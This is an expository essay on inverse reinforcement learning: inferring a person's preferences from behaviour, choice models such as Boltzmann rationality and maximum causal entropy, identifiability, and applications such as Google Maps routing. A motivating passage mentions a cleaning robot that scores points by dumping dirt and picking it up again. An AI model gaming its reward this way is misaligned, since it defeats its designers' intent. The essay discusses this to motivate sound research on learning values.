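# How accurate a model of human behaviour must be to infer preferences from it

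## What it means to infer preferences from behaviour

Inferring preferences from behaviour means working out what someone wants by watching what they do. Economists do it to predict how people will respond to a new tax, and psychologists study how ordinary people infer one another's preferences. Computer scientists try to automate it, so that a machine can learn a person's aims without anyone having to write them down. They call this problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In each field the observer sees only actions, so they have to assume something about how wants produce actions. No assumption simple enough to use is fully true of people, and it is far from obvious how much this affects the accuracy of the inferred preferences.

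Suppose a woman walks from her house to a café and finds it closed. An observer who assumes she knew the opening hours would naturally conclude that she wanted the walk. An observer who allows that she did not know them will conclude that she wanted something to drink. Both reason correctly from the same behaviour, but they disagree about what she wants because they make different assumptions about what she knew. The example comes from an essay by Steinhardt and Evans on what goes wrong when inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a wrong model of the person.

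Suppose a coffee is worth $c$ to her, the walk itself is worth $w$, and staying at home is worth 0. The first observer assumes she knew she couldn't get coffee, so she was comparing $w$ with 0, and since she went, $w$ must be positive. The second observer assumes she thought the café was open with probability $q$, so she was comparing $qc + w$ with 0. If, for example, $q = 0.8$, $c = 5$ and $w = -2$, the sum is 2 and she goes, although she dislikes the walk. In that case the first observer has the sign of $w$ wrong and has learned nothing about $c$.

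Inferring preferences from behaviour means distinguishing three things: the behaviour (a woman walked to the café), the preference (for coffee, or for walking), and the assumption that links them (what she knew, and that she acts sensibly on what she knows). Steinhardt and Evans stress that nobody observes a person's values or beliefs directly. Behaviour can be observed, but it too takes some interpreting. They imagine a video of two pilots in which someone attacks one of them and he hits back by reflex. It is contentious whether the blow is an action that tells us about his values or just something his body did, and anyone who feeds the video to an algorithm has to decide before the inference starts.

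### The same thing in symbols

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, a description of someone acting step by step in a world that responds partly by chance. It has these parts:

- A set of states $S$, the situations the person can be in, and a set of actions $A$.
- The dynamics $\tau(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$.
- The reward function $R(s, a, s')$, a number for each such step, standing for how much the person wants it.
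- The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that lies three steps off counts for 7.29 now.

A course of events is worth the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ represents behaviour by giving the probability of each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies $R$ and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the observer is given a Markov decision process without its reward, along with some record of what the person did, and has to find $R$.

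What remains is the link between the two. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it a very general form, and it is the form to keep in mind from here on. A behavioural model is a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy: tell it what someone wants, and it returns how she will act. One such function returns the best possible policy. Another, Boltzmann rationality, returns a policy that favours better actions without always choosing the best. The person's actual behaviour comes from some other function $g$, the true one, applied to her true reward function $R^*$. The observer, who sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and believes in $f$, looks for a reward function $R_H$ such that

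$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

The model is correctly specified if $f$ and $g$ are the same function, and misspecified if they differ at all. When it is misspecified, $R_H$ may or may not resemble $R^*$.

The equation rests on three idealised assumptions. The first is that the observer has seen enough to know the whole policy, whereas real data are a finite set of episodes. The second is that some reward function reproduces the behaviour under $f$. There may be none. For example, an observer who believes that people always take the single best action cannot explain someone who occasionally takes a clearly worse one. The third is that there is a true $R^*$ to find. Skalse and Abate call this last assumption reasonable without discussing it further, which is fair for a mathematical paper, but a reader who doubts that people have settled preferences will think it the largest of the three.

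In this notation, the first café observer's mistake is in $f$. A plain Markov decision process cannot represent a person who is wrong about her situation, because her policy responds to the state itself rather than to her beliefs about it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), makes some of these beliefs explicit by writing the policy as a function of the reward, the discount factor and the dynamics the person believes in. Economists often assume that those beliefs match the true probabilities, an assumption they call rational expectations and Rawat and Rust describe as strong. The café observer assumed even more, because he supposed the woman knew the café was shut that day, while rational expectations would only require her to know how often it is shut at that hour.

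### Copying a skill and learning what someone wants

People come to this problem with two different aims, and a wrong reward function costs them very different amounts.

Some people infer preferences from behaviour in order to copy a skill. An engineer records an expert driver, infers a reward function from the recording, and trains a machine on it. If the machine then drives well, it hardly matters whether the reward function is what the driver had in mind. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's under the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from the car ahead. A machine whose driving accumulates the same (discounted) total of each feature as the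 expert's earns the same reward, whatever the weights are, and it can match those totals even if the weights it was trained on are wrong.

This tolerance holds only while the machine acts in much the same world. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers trained two versions of a simulated four-legged "ant". They trained the first by a method that imitates demonstrations and whose reward signal is tied to the training conditions. They trained the second by a method designed to separate out a reward function that carries over to new conditions. When they disabled two of the legs, the first ant failed completely, while the second worked out a new way to crawl. So even someone who only wants a skill has some reason to care about the reward when conditions change.

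The other aim is to learn what the person wants, so the reward function is itself the goal. Economists make nearly the same distinction between "reduced-form" work, which summarises behaviour, and "structural" work, which tries to recover the preferences behind it. Rawat and Rust illustrate the use of structural work with Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied little, so past data hold almost no evidence of what Danes would do under a low one. A team that included Rust inferred what car owners want from their choices under the high tax, then computed what they would do under other tax rates. The team concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A summary of past behaviour could not support the claim about who is better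 off, because that is a claim about preferences. If the team had the preferences wrong, that claim could be wrong too, even if their model fitted the old sales figures well.

AI researchers pursue the second aim because it is very hard to write a reward function that never rewards the wrong thing. A cleaning robot that earns a point for every load of dirt it picks up scores highest by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) mentions the same difficulty in tasks as ordinary as getting a robot arm to grasp an object safely or a language model to keep a polite tone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is the best-known advocate of instead having machines learn human values from human behaviour. As Steinhardt and Evans describe the proposal, it would eventually have to work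 for AI systems much more powerful than any person and acting far more widely. Such systems would meet situations that nobody had demonstrated, with only the inferred reward to guide them. An assistant that had drawn the first observer's conclusion about the café might send its owner on longer walks without mentioning the opening hours.

Inferring preferences from behaviour is attractive partly because the data already exist and nobody has to label them. In principle, any record of what people did will serve, from website logs to history books, but Steinhardt and Evans think most of this material is very hard to use in practice, since a film or a book is not divided into states and actions. Where the records are clearly structured, the method can work at great scale. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application they know of, which inferred route preferences from 110 million Google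 Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. It succeeded even though its model of travellers can hardly be exact, but recommending routes is closer to copying a skill than to finding out what travellers care about.

### Where the problem comes from

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, under the name of revealed preference. Skalse and Abate point out that this work mostly deals with single choices, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) deals with sequences. In control engineering, *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control* (Kalaba and Bellman, 1963) posed an early version of the problem for sequences. A year later, Rudolf Kalman asked which objectives would make a given rule for steering a simple (linear) system optimal, a question now known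 as inverse optimal control. In 1973 the economist Daniel McFadden developed a method for inferring preferences from choices that look random from outside, on the assumption that people respond to things the observer cannot see. Rust extended it in 1987 to people who plan ahead, which founded the field of dynamic discrete choice. In computer science, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form and named both aims, acquiring a skill and finding out what reward a "natural system" is optimising. Rawat and Rust describe dynamic discrete choice and IRL as independent in origin, though not entirely, since Russell's 1998 paper, *Learning agents for uncertain environments*, cites Rust on whether people behave as dynamic programming says they should. In cognitive science, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum,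 2009) used the same mathematics to propose that people understand each other by inverting a model of how a roughly rational person plans, given what she believes. This is a theory of the observer, so it can be true even if the people being observed are not very rational.

### The question

Skalse and Abate hold that nobody will ever build a behavioural model wholly free of error, except perhaps for very narrow domains. If so, $f$ and $g$ always differ outside those domains. We then need to know whether, for any error in the reward function that someone is willing to tolerate, there is a size of model error below which the inferred reward always stays within that tolerance, and whether a realistic model of a person could get below it. The second question matters as much as the first, since a guarantee that held only for models accurate to one part in a million would not help anyone infer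 preferences from everyday human behaviour.

The café example does not settle how accurate a model must be. The first observer was wrong about a single fact and inferred a preference of the wrong sign, but whether his error was small depends on how we measure it. It was tiny if we count the facts he got wrong, but as large as possible if we compare predicted with actual behaviour. Given the woman's true preferences ($c = 5$, $w = -2$), his model predicts that she stays at home, when in fact she goes out. We also need a separate measure of error in the inferred preference. A sensible measure would ignore some differences, such as doubling every number in a reward function, because they do not change the best course of action.

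## Writing down a model of choice and inverting it

Almost every method of inferring preferences from behaviour follows the same four steps. The observer decides which reward functions to consider, chooses a behavioural model, works out what the model predicts for each reward function, and ranks the reward functions by how well those predictions fit what the person did.

The observer's choice of which reward functions to consider affects which preferences he can infer and how much data he needs. If he is studying a commuter who picks a route to work each morning, he could assign a separate reward to every stretch of road. This can represent almost any preference about roads, but it requires data on every stretch. He could instead assume that her reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as travel time, distance and tolls. He then has only three weights to estimate, but will miss any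 preference the features leave out, such as a liking for the road along the river. A neural network is a compromise because it can combine the features in ways that nobody specified beforehand.

### Three models of choice

The oldest behavioural model is optimality. Write $R(s,a)$ for the reward of action $a$ in situation $s$, averaged over where the action may lead. The value of the action is

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

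that is, the reward now plus the discounted value of doing the best thing ever after. This is Bellman's equation. An optimal person always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$. Unless there is a tie, the model gives that action probability 1 and every other action probability 0, so a single slip is enough to rule out the person's true reward function. Rawat and Rust call this problem statistical degeneracy.

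Boltzmann rationality allows for slips, and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently she chooses. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows her choices get closer to optimal. She is $e^\beta$ times as likely to choose an action whose value is higher by 1. Oddly, she values each action as if she were going to act perfectly from the next step on, even though she will keep making mistakes.

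Maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, removes the oddity. It keeps the exponential rule but replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smoothed version:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a} e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

This is the soft Bellman equation. A person who follows it maximises her discounted reward plus a bonus of $1/\beta$ times the entropy of her choices, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which measures how unpredictable she is in each situation. The word "causal" means that the bonus includes only the randomness in her own choices. An earlier version from 2008 also included the randomness of the world, which Rawat and Rust say makes the modelled person risk-seeking wherever outcomes depend on chance.

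The two exponential models agree on a single choice but can predict different behaviour over a sequence of choices. Suppose a driver can get to town by turning left, where there is one road, or right, where the road soon splits into two. All three routes are equally good, ignoring discounting. A Boltzmann-rational driver compares the best route on the left with the best on the right, finds a tie, and turns each way half the time. Under maximum causal entropy, each of the three routes is equally likely, so she turns right two-thirds of the time.

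Now suppose that half of all drivers turn left. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the roads are equally good. One who assumes maximum causal entropy with $\beta = 1$, and takes the two right-hand roads to be equally good, concludes that the left-hand road is better by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. In a straight choice between two roads, that gap would produce a two-to-one preference. It isn't clear which observer has the better model, because that depends on how different the right-hand roads are. It makes sense for more drivers to turn right if the roads differ enough that some drivers have reasons for each, but not if they are two lanes round the same roundabout.

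### The same formula from economics

Economists in the tradition of McFadden and Rust derive the soft Bellman equation from a model of a person who always takes the best action, but part of whose reward the observer never sees. The full reward of action $a$ is $R(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is the hidden part, which she knows when she chooses. It might represent a need to buy petrol on the way.

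Suppose these hidden terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, with scale $\sigma$. The difference between two such draws follows the logistic curve, so with two actions

$$P(A) = P\big(\varepsilon(B) - \varepsilon(A) \le Q(s,A) - Q(s,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(s,A) - Q(s,B))/\sigma}}.$$

With more actions, the result is the multinomial logit formula, which is the exponential rule above with $\beta = 1/\sigma$. When she plans ahead, she doesn't yet know tomorrow's hidden terms, so she values a future situation at the average, over those terms, of the best she will be able to do there. For Gumbel draws with mean zero, that average is $\sigma \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$. This is $V(s)$ in the soft Bellman equation, so the economists' model and maximum causal entropy give the same choice probabilities for every reward function.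 With a discount factor of 0, the model reduces to McFadden's original logit for single choices, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

Modellers use the Gumbel distribution largely for convenience. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive and note that other natural choices, such as the normal distribution, give no such closed formula and take considerable computation. They find it just as restrictive to assume that the hidden terms are independent from one period to the next. For example, a commuter who needs petrol today and doesn't buy any will still need it tomorrow.

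The formulas agree, but each comes with a different explanation of why a person sometimes takes the action with the lower $Q$. It may be a mistake, as in Boltzmann rationality, or she may have had a reason the observer couldn't see, as in economics. If we take the entropy bonus literally, she likes to be unpredictable, though Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone should. Maximum entropy can also be read as caution by the observer, who assumes no more regularity than the data require. For a single choice, no amount of data on how often she takes each action can show which explanation is right. Anyone who wants to help her needs to know, because it would help to correct a mistake but not a choice she made for a good reason.

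### A choice made 73 per cent of the time

Suppose someone picks A over B in 73 of 100 choices. With two options, both exponential models reduce to

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_A - R_B)}},$$

which statisticians also use for comparative judgements, under the name of the Bradley–Terry model. Solving for the exponent gives $\beta (R_A - R_B) = \log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. So the data fix the product of her consistency and the reward gap. If $\beta$ is 1, the gap is 1; if $\beta$ is 2, the gap is 0.5. Most researchers settle the matter by convention, as van der Laan and colleagues do when they set the parameter to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

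The convention does no harm as long as she is equally consistent in all her choices. If she also picks A over C 88 per cent of the time, the exponent for that choice is 2, and the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B whatever the value of $\beta$. But if she chose between A and B late at night and made the other choices after breakfast, part of the difference between the two rates may come from tiredness, and an observer who assumes a single $\beta$ will attribute all of it to her preferences.

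The same formula shows how Bayesian inference works on a handful of choices. Suppose the gap is equally likely at the start to be $+1$, meaning she prefers A, or $-1$, meaning she prefers B. With $\beta = 1$, she picks the better option 73 per cent of the time. She chooses A, A and B. The probability of this sequence is $0.73 \times 0.73 \times 0.27 \approx 0.144$ if the gap is $+1$ and $0.27 \times 0.27 \times 0.73 \approx 0.053$ if it is $-1$. Dividing the first figure by the sum of the two gives a probability of about 73 per cent that she prefers A. A single choice of A would give the same result, because the B cancels out one of the two As.

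An observer who assumed $\beta = 2$ would end at 88 per cent after the same three choices, so a wrong belief about her consistency makes him too sure or not sure enough. An observer who assumed she always chose optimally could draw no conclusion, because the sequence has probability zero under both hypotheses.

### Four ways of finding the reward

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from optimality and characterises every reward function under which the observed policy $\pi$ is optimal. The condition is that in each situation the observed action is worth at least as much as any other:

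$$Q^\pi(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q^\pi(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the value of taking an action and then following $\pi$. For a fixed policy these values are weighted sums of rewards, so the conditions are linear inequalities and standard software solves them fast. Many reward functions satisfy them, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for the reward function under which the observed action beats the runner-up by the widest margin. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich refined the idea in 2006 by demanding a wider margin over behaviour that differs more from the demonstration. Maximum-margin methods are cheap, since each step needs only the best plan under the current reward. As Rawat and Rust relate, Ziebart and colleagues objected that these methods treat the demonstration as a clear winner, when real demonstrations are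 noisy and sometimes poor.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, extends the A, A, B example from two reward functions to a whole space of them. The observer states a prior probability for each reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions under Boltzmann rationality, and gets a posterior distribution. The space is too large to search completely, so a program takes a random walk through it that visits probable reward functions more often. The result is a range of answers with some indication of how much they differ, which is useful to anyone who has to act on them. But the program has to solve the planning problem again for every reward function it tries, and with little data the prior has a large influence. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin rule amounts to picking the single most probable reward function under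 a prior that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. Using the margin rule therefore means making an implicit assumption about what people want.

Ziebart's method treats the reward as a weighted sum of features and finds the most random policy that matches the person's average discounted total of each feature. This is the maximum causal entropy policy for some set of weights. To find the weights, a program solves the soft Bellman equation for its current weights, computes the resulting policy's feature totals, and adjusts each weight in proportion to the mismatch. If the commuter pays two tolls a week and the current weights predict five, the program makes tolls less attractive and repeats the calculation. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the search can't get stuck at a local optimum. In its classic form, though, the method requires known dynamics, a list of every situation,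 and a solution to the planning problem at every round.

Econometricians maximise the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices under the logit model. Rawat and Rust show that the slope of the log-likelihood is Ziebart's mismatch between observed and predicted feature totals, so the two methods give the same weights when they use the same features and data. The econometricians have put more effort into the computation and the statistical error of the result. Rust's original algorithm solves the planning problem for every trial set of weights, and the work in each step grows with the cube of the number of situations. In 1993 Hotz and Miller avoided most of this work by taking the choice frequencies from the data and, for a reward with $K$ features, solving $K + 1$ systems of linear equations once at the start. Noise in the frequencies carries over into the estimated weights, which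 matters most for situations that few people were in.

Classical econometric methods also provide confidence intervals, but they require the reward function to have a simple, fixed form. Flexible machine learning methods typically lack valid confidence intervals, according to van der Laan and colleagues, whose paper tries to provide them. Both kinds of interval assume that the behavioural model is correct. They narrow as data accumulate, even if the model is wrong and the estimate is converging on the wrong reward.

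### Where rough models have worked

The Google Maps result mentioned earlier comes from Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They treated the world's roads as a decision process with about 200 million states, where each road segment is a state and each turn is an action. The trips came from a two-week period, and the team kept a further 10 million for testing. Their largest reward model has 360 million parameters because it gives every connection in the road network its own adjustment.

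The reported improvement of 16 to 24 per cent is in the share of predicted routes that match the traveller's actual route segment for segment. For driving worldwide, that share rose from 42.8 per cent under a hand-tuned rule (travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns) to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 16 per cent. The 24 per cent gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and comes from only nine test cities. An exact match is a harsh standard for drives that average about a hundred segments. The overlap between predicted and actual routes, a more lenient measure, rose only from 69 to 72 per cent for driving worldwide. The travellers were also using the app's navigation, so some of them were presumably following its suggestions rather than their own preferences.

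In the nine cities, the team also ran several behavioural models with the same large reward model, which directly tests how much the choice of behavioural model matters to prediction. The table gives the percentage of routes predicted exactly.

| Behavioural model | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| Boltzmann rationality | 49.9 | 55.5 |
| Maximum entropy | 50.1 | 54.9 |
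| Maximum entropy for a limited number of steps, then the best route | 50.3 | 55.6 |

Optimality does worst, though it reaches 48.5 per cent for driving with a somewhat simpler reward model. The other three are almost level, and Boltzmann rationality beats maximum entropy for two-wheelers but not for cars. The team developed the mixed model and suggest that it does best because people weigh up the next stretch carefully and approximate the rest. That may be so, but it leads the runner-up by only about 0.2 points, a difference the team call statistically significant only by a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. The reward model mattered more. Reducing it to a weighted sum of features lowered maximum entropy's score for driving from 50.1 to 45.2 per cent.

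For predicting routes, a rough model of the driver seems to be good enough, or at least a slightly less rough one adds very little. But the inferred rewards may not be what drivers want. Nobody knows the drivers' true reward function, so the team couldn't check theirs against it, and they write that their inferred function will inevitably include some rewards that don't reflect true preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the program accounted for this by assigning a large positive reward to the gated segment. This improved the predictions, but only by treating the effect of a map error as a preference for that segment.

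The other well-known success is the work of Baker and colleagues on how people infer one another's goals. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move around a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals and a wall that in some versions had a gap. The researchers told participants that the dot was an intelligent alien on its way to one of the goals. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

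Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the output of several models. In each, the alien incurs a small penalty for every move until it reaches its goal and chooses its moves by an exponential rule, and Bayes' rule turns its path into probabilities for the three goals. The best match came from a model with $\beta = 2$ in which the alien could also change its goal, with probability 0.25 after each step. Its output followed people's ratings closely across the conditions, including subtle ones. For example, when the wall had a gap but the alien went round the wall, viewers soon lowered their ratings for the goal straight through the gap, and the model's probability for that goal fell too. A model with a fixed goal could account for a change of direction only as noise, so inferences about the alien depended on whether the model allowed its goal to change.

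This is good evidence for their theory of observers, at least for dots in mazes. The researchers scored their models by how closely they matched the viewers' ratings, so a mistake shared by the viewers and a model would have counted as a success. Since the aliens were animations, the experiment also couldn't show whether the same inference would be right about a person.

Researchers can check inferred preferences against true ones if they make the agents themselves. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, the experimenters set in advance how much virtual agents liked three features of a landscape, and participants watched the agents. Afterwards, 99.3 per cent of participants rated those preferences more accurately than if they had learned nothing. But an agent built to follow a set of reward weights has preferences that are much easier to infer than those of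 a person, who has no such set.

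## What behaviour leaves open when the model is right

Even with an exactly correct behavioural model and enough observation to know a person's whole policy, an observer can't determine her reward function, because many reward functions produce the same policy. The question of identifiability is how many such reward functions there are and how they differ.

Before measuring how much error a wrong model causes, we have to know what behaviour leaves open even when the model is right. Otherwise, if we compared an inferred reward function with the true one number by number, we would find differences even with a perfect model, and we would wrongly attribute them to flaws in the model. Also, if the right model can't settle a question about preferences, no other model can settle it reliably. If two people want different things but behave identically, any method that uses only behaviour gives the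 same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

### Changes that keep the ranking of policies

A reward function ranks policies by the average discounted reward each would collect in a given environment. Three kinds of change to a reward function keep this ranking the same, so they don't affect any choice between policies in that environment.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward, and so the value of every policy, by the same positive number.

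Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action but keeps their average:

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, R_2(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, R_1(s,a,s').$$

Suppose a commuter's bus gets her to work late half the time. She might value the trip at 4 when she is on time and 0 when she is late, or the other way round. The average is 2 either way, so we can't tell from her use of the bus whether she prefers to be on time or late. If the bus got her there on time nine times out of ten, the trip would be worth 3.6 on average in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

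Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every situation and sets

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Each step adds the discounted potential of the situation she enters to her reward and subtracts the potential of the one she leaves. The amount added when she enters a situation cancels the amount subtracted when she leaves it, so over a whole course of events only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, from leaving the starting situation. This term is the same for every policy. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all situations have the same potential.

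Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when these three changes, in any order, turn one into the other. The theorem applies to one environment with fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, and it assumes that every situation can be reached. The harder part of the proof is showing that no other changes preserve the ranking.

If a person is Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$, her policy determines her reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution, as Skalse and others showed in 2022. The same is true under maximum causal entropy. So when either model is right, unlimited data are enough to work out how she ranks every policy, including policies she would hardly ever follow. If she always acts optimally, her behaviour shows which action is best but not how much worse the second-best is, and Skalse and Abate proved that it never determines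 the whole ranking. A person who makes mistakes reveals more about her preferences, because how rarely she makes a mistake shows how bad it would be for her.

### Two reward functions and one pair of paths

Suppose a woman can leave home by a north path, which leads to a café, or by a south path, which leads to a park. From either place all she can do is walk home, and then she chooses again. Her discount factor is 0.9. Here are two reward functions she might have:

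| Step | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| North path, from home to the café | 2 | 11 |
| South path, from home to the park | 3 | 3 |
| Café to home | 0 | −10 |
| Park to home | 0 | 0 |

Under $R_1$ she slightly prefers the south path and is indifferent to the walk home. Under $R_2$ she loves the north path and hates leaving the café. $R_2$ is $R_1$ after potential shaping, with a potential of 10 for the café and 0 elsewhere, although the two seem to describe very different people. Shaping adds 9 to the reward for going to the café and subtracts 10 one step later, when 10 is worth 9 after discounting. An outing to the north is therefore worth 2 under $R_1$ and $11 + 0.9 \times (-10) = 2$ under $R_2$. An outing to the south is worth 3 under both. With $\beta = 1$, both exponential models predict that she goes south 73 per cent of the time, whichever reward function she has.

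Now suppose the council diverts the north path so that it also ends at the park. If the numbers in the table belong to the paths themselves, going north is worth 2 under $R_1$ and 11 under $R_2$. The value is higher under $R_2$ because she still gets the extra reward for going north but never reaches the café, where it would have been subtracted. The best route is still south under $R_1$, but it is now north under $R_2$. With $\beta = 1$, she would go north 27 per cent of the time under $R_1$ and more than 99.9 per cent of the time under $R_2$.

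If she got the extra 9 for arriving at the café rather than for taking the path itself, she wouldn't get it for a walk that ended at the park, and south would still be best under $R_2$. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping on its own preserves the best policies under any dynamics. But redistribution allows any reward for a step that never happens, and before the diversion nobody had walked north and ended up at the park. So we can't tell from her old behaviour which version of $R_2$ is right.

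Changing the discount factor causes a problem even without redistribution. With a discount factor of 0.5, an outing to the north is worth 2 under $R_1$ and 6 under $R_2$, because the later deduction now counts for less.

### How much is missing

For maximum causal entropy, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward function that fits a given policy:

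$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Here $v$ can be any function of the situation. Each choice of $v$ gives exactly one reward function that produces the policy, and $v(s)$ is then the value $V(s)$ in the soft Bellman equation. The policy therefore leaves one number per situation undetermined. The example has four unknown rewards and the policy has one free probability, so three numbers remain undetermined, one for each of the three situations. Cao and colleagues describe the difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones.

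The simplest choice is to set $v$ to zero everywhere, which makes the reward of each action $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s)$. In the example this gives −1.31 for the north path, −0.31 for the south path and 0 for both walks home. This reward differs from both $R_1$ and $R_2$, but van der Laan and colleagues prove that it gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. For instance, always going south beats always going north by about 5.26 under all three reward functions. Someone who only wants to compare policies in the environment where they collected the data therefore doesn't need the true reward.

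### Watching people under different conditions

Someone who needs to pin down the reward function further can look for more varied data. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour under two different discount factors, or under sufficiently different dynamics, can determine the reward function up to an added constant. This works because the same reward function has to fit both conditions, while either condition alone leaves one number per situation undetermined.

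Suppose a second woman in the example has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. If those rewards are $R_1$, she also goes south 73 per cent of the time, but if they are $R_2$, she goes north 95 per cent of the time. The two women's choices together reveal the difference between the two paths and the difference between the two walks home. They don't show whether the women prefer going out to coming home, because every walk out is followed by a walk back. If the women could also stay at home, their choices would show that too.

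*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. The test applies to two people in the same environment with different discount factors. For every pair of actions in each situation, it subtracts one action's probabilities for the next situation from the other's, which gives a row of numbers. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the number of linearly independent rows is one less than the number of situations. The example has three situations, so it needs two independent rows. The choice between north and south supplies one, and the option of staying at home supplies the other. Rolland and colleagues give a similar condition for people in different environments, but warn that it can mislead when the dynamics are only estimated, because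 small errors can change the number of independent rows.

A single person's behaviour can be enough if her reward depends only on the situation she is in and not on what she does there. Rolland and colleagues note that the same condition then applies. The method that taught the simulated ant to crawl on two legs relies on this restriction. According to Rawat and Rust, its guarantee also requires that each action has only one possible outcome. Kim and colleagues (2021) studied problems of limited length under maximum entropy. Their condition is that the graph of possible moves between situations must be "coverable" and "aperiodic". Aperiodic means that the moves don't force the person into a fixed rhythm. In the example they do, because she is at home at every other step.

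These results are encouraging, but they require that the people share one reward function and that the observer know how each of them discounts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies the case where the observer does not know the discount factors. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors the researchers tried had a reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour, but about 40 per cent of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. In the researchers' full test problems, only the correct discount factors allowed an exact fit, so more experts may help. The results for different dynamics also assume that the reward for an action stays the same when its consequences change, which is false for a commuter who takes the bus to be on time.

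Rolland and colleagues prove that, however many people we watch, the reward function is never identifiable, even up to a constant, if some part of the situation changes by itself and nothing else affects it. The weather is an example. If sunshine makes a woman much happier, but by the same amount whatever she does, we can't learn this from her choices. This doesn't matter for choosing her route to the café, but it would matter a great deal when advising her on whether to move to a sunnier country.

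### Fixing the rest by assumption

Rawat and Rust credit economists, including Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994), and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), with a similar finding that choices alone don't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. Economists usually assume the beliefs and discount factor, then normalise the reward by assuming that one "anchor" action in each situation has a known reward, often zero. This supplies the one number per situation that the policy leaves undetermined, and the other rewards can then be calculated.

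The normalisation can be harmful because it never worsens the fit. Suppose the woman's true reward function is $R_2$, and an economist assumes that the walks home are worth 0 and the south path 3. He will infer $R_1$, which matches her choices perfectly, but he will wrongly predict that she will mostly go south after the diversion.

Sometimes there is a good reason for the anchor. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied readers of serial fiction and assumed that a reader who quits gets nothing further from the series. That seems reasonable, at least if readers who quit don't come back. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general normalisation, which fixes the average reward in each situation under some reference policy. Taking that average from other data in which the rewards were observed seems better than choosing zero for convenience, but the observer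 often lacks such data.

Another option is to restrict the reward function to a weighted sum of features. Rolland and colleagues show that fewer features make the reward easier to identify, but behaviour in one environment may not reveal that an important feature is missing.

### When people discount differently

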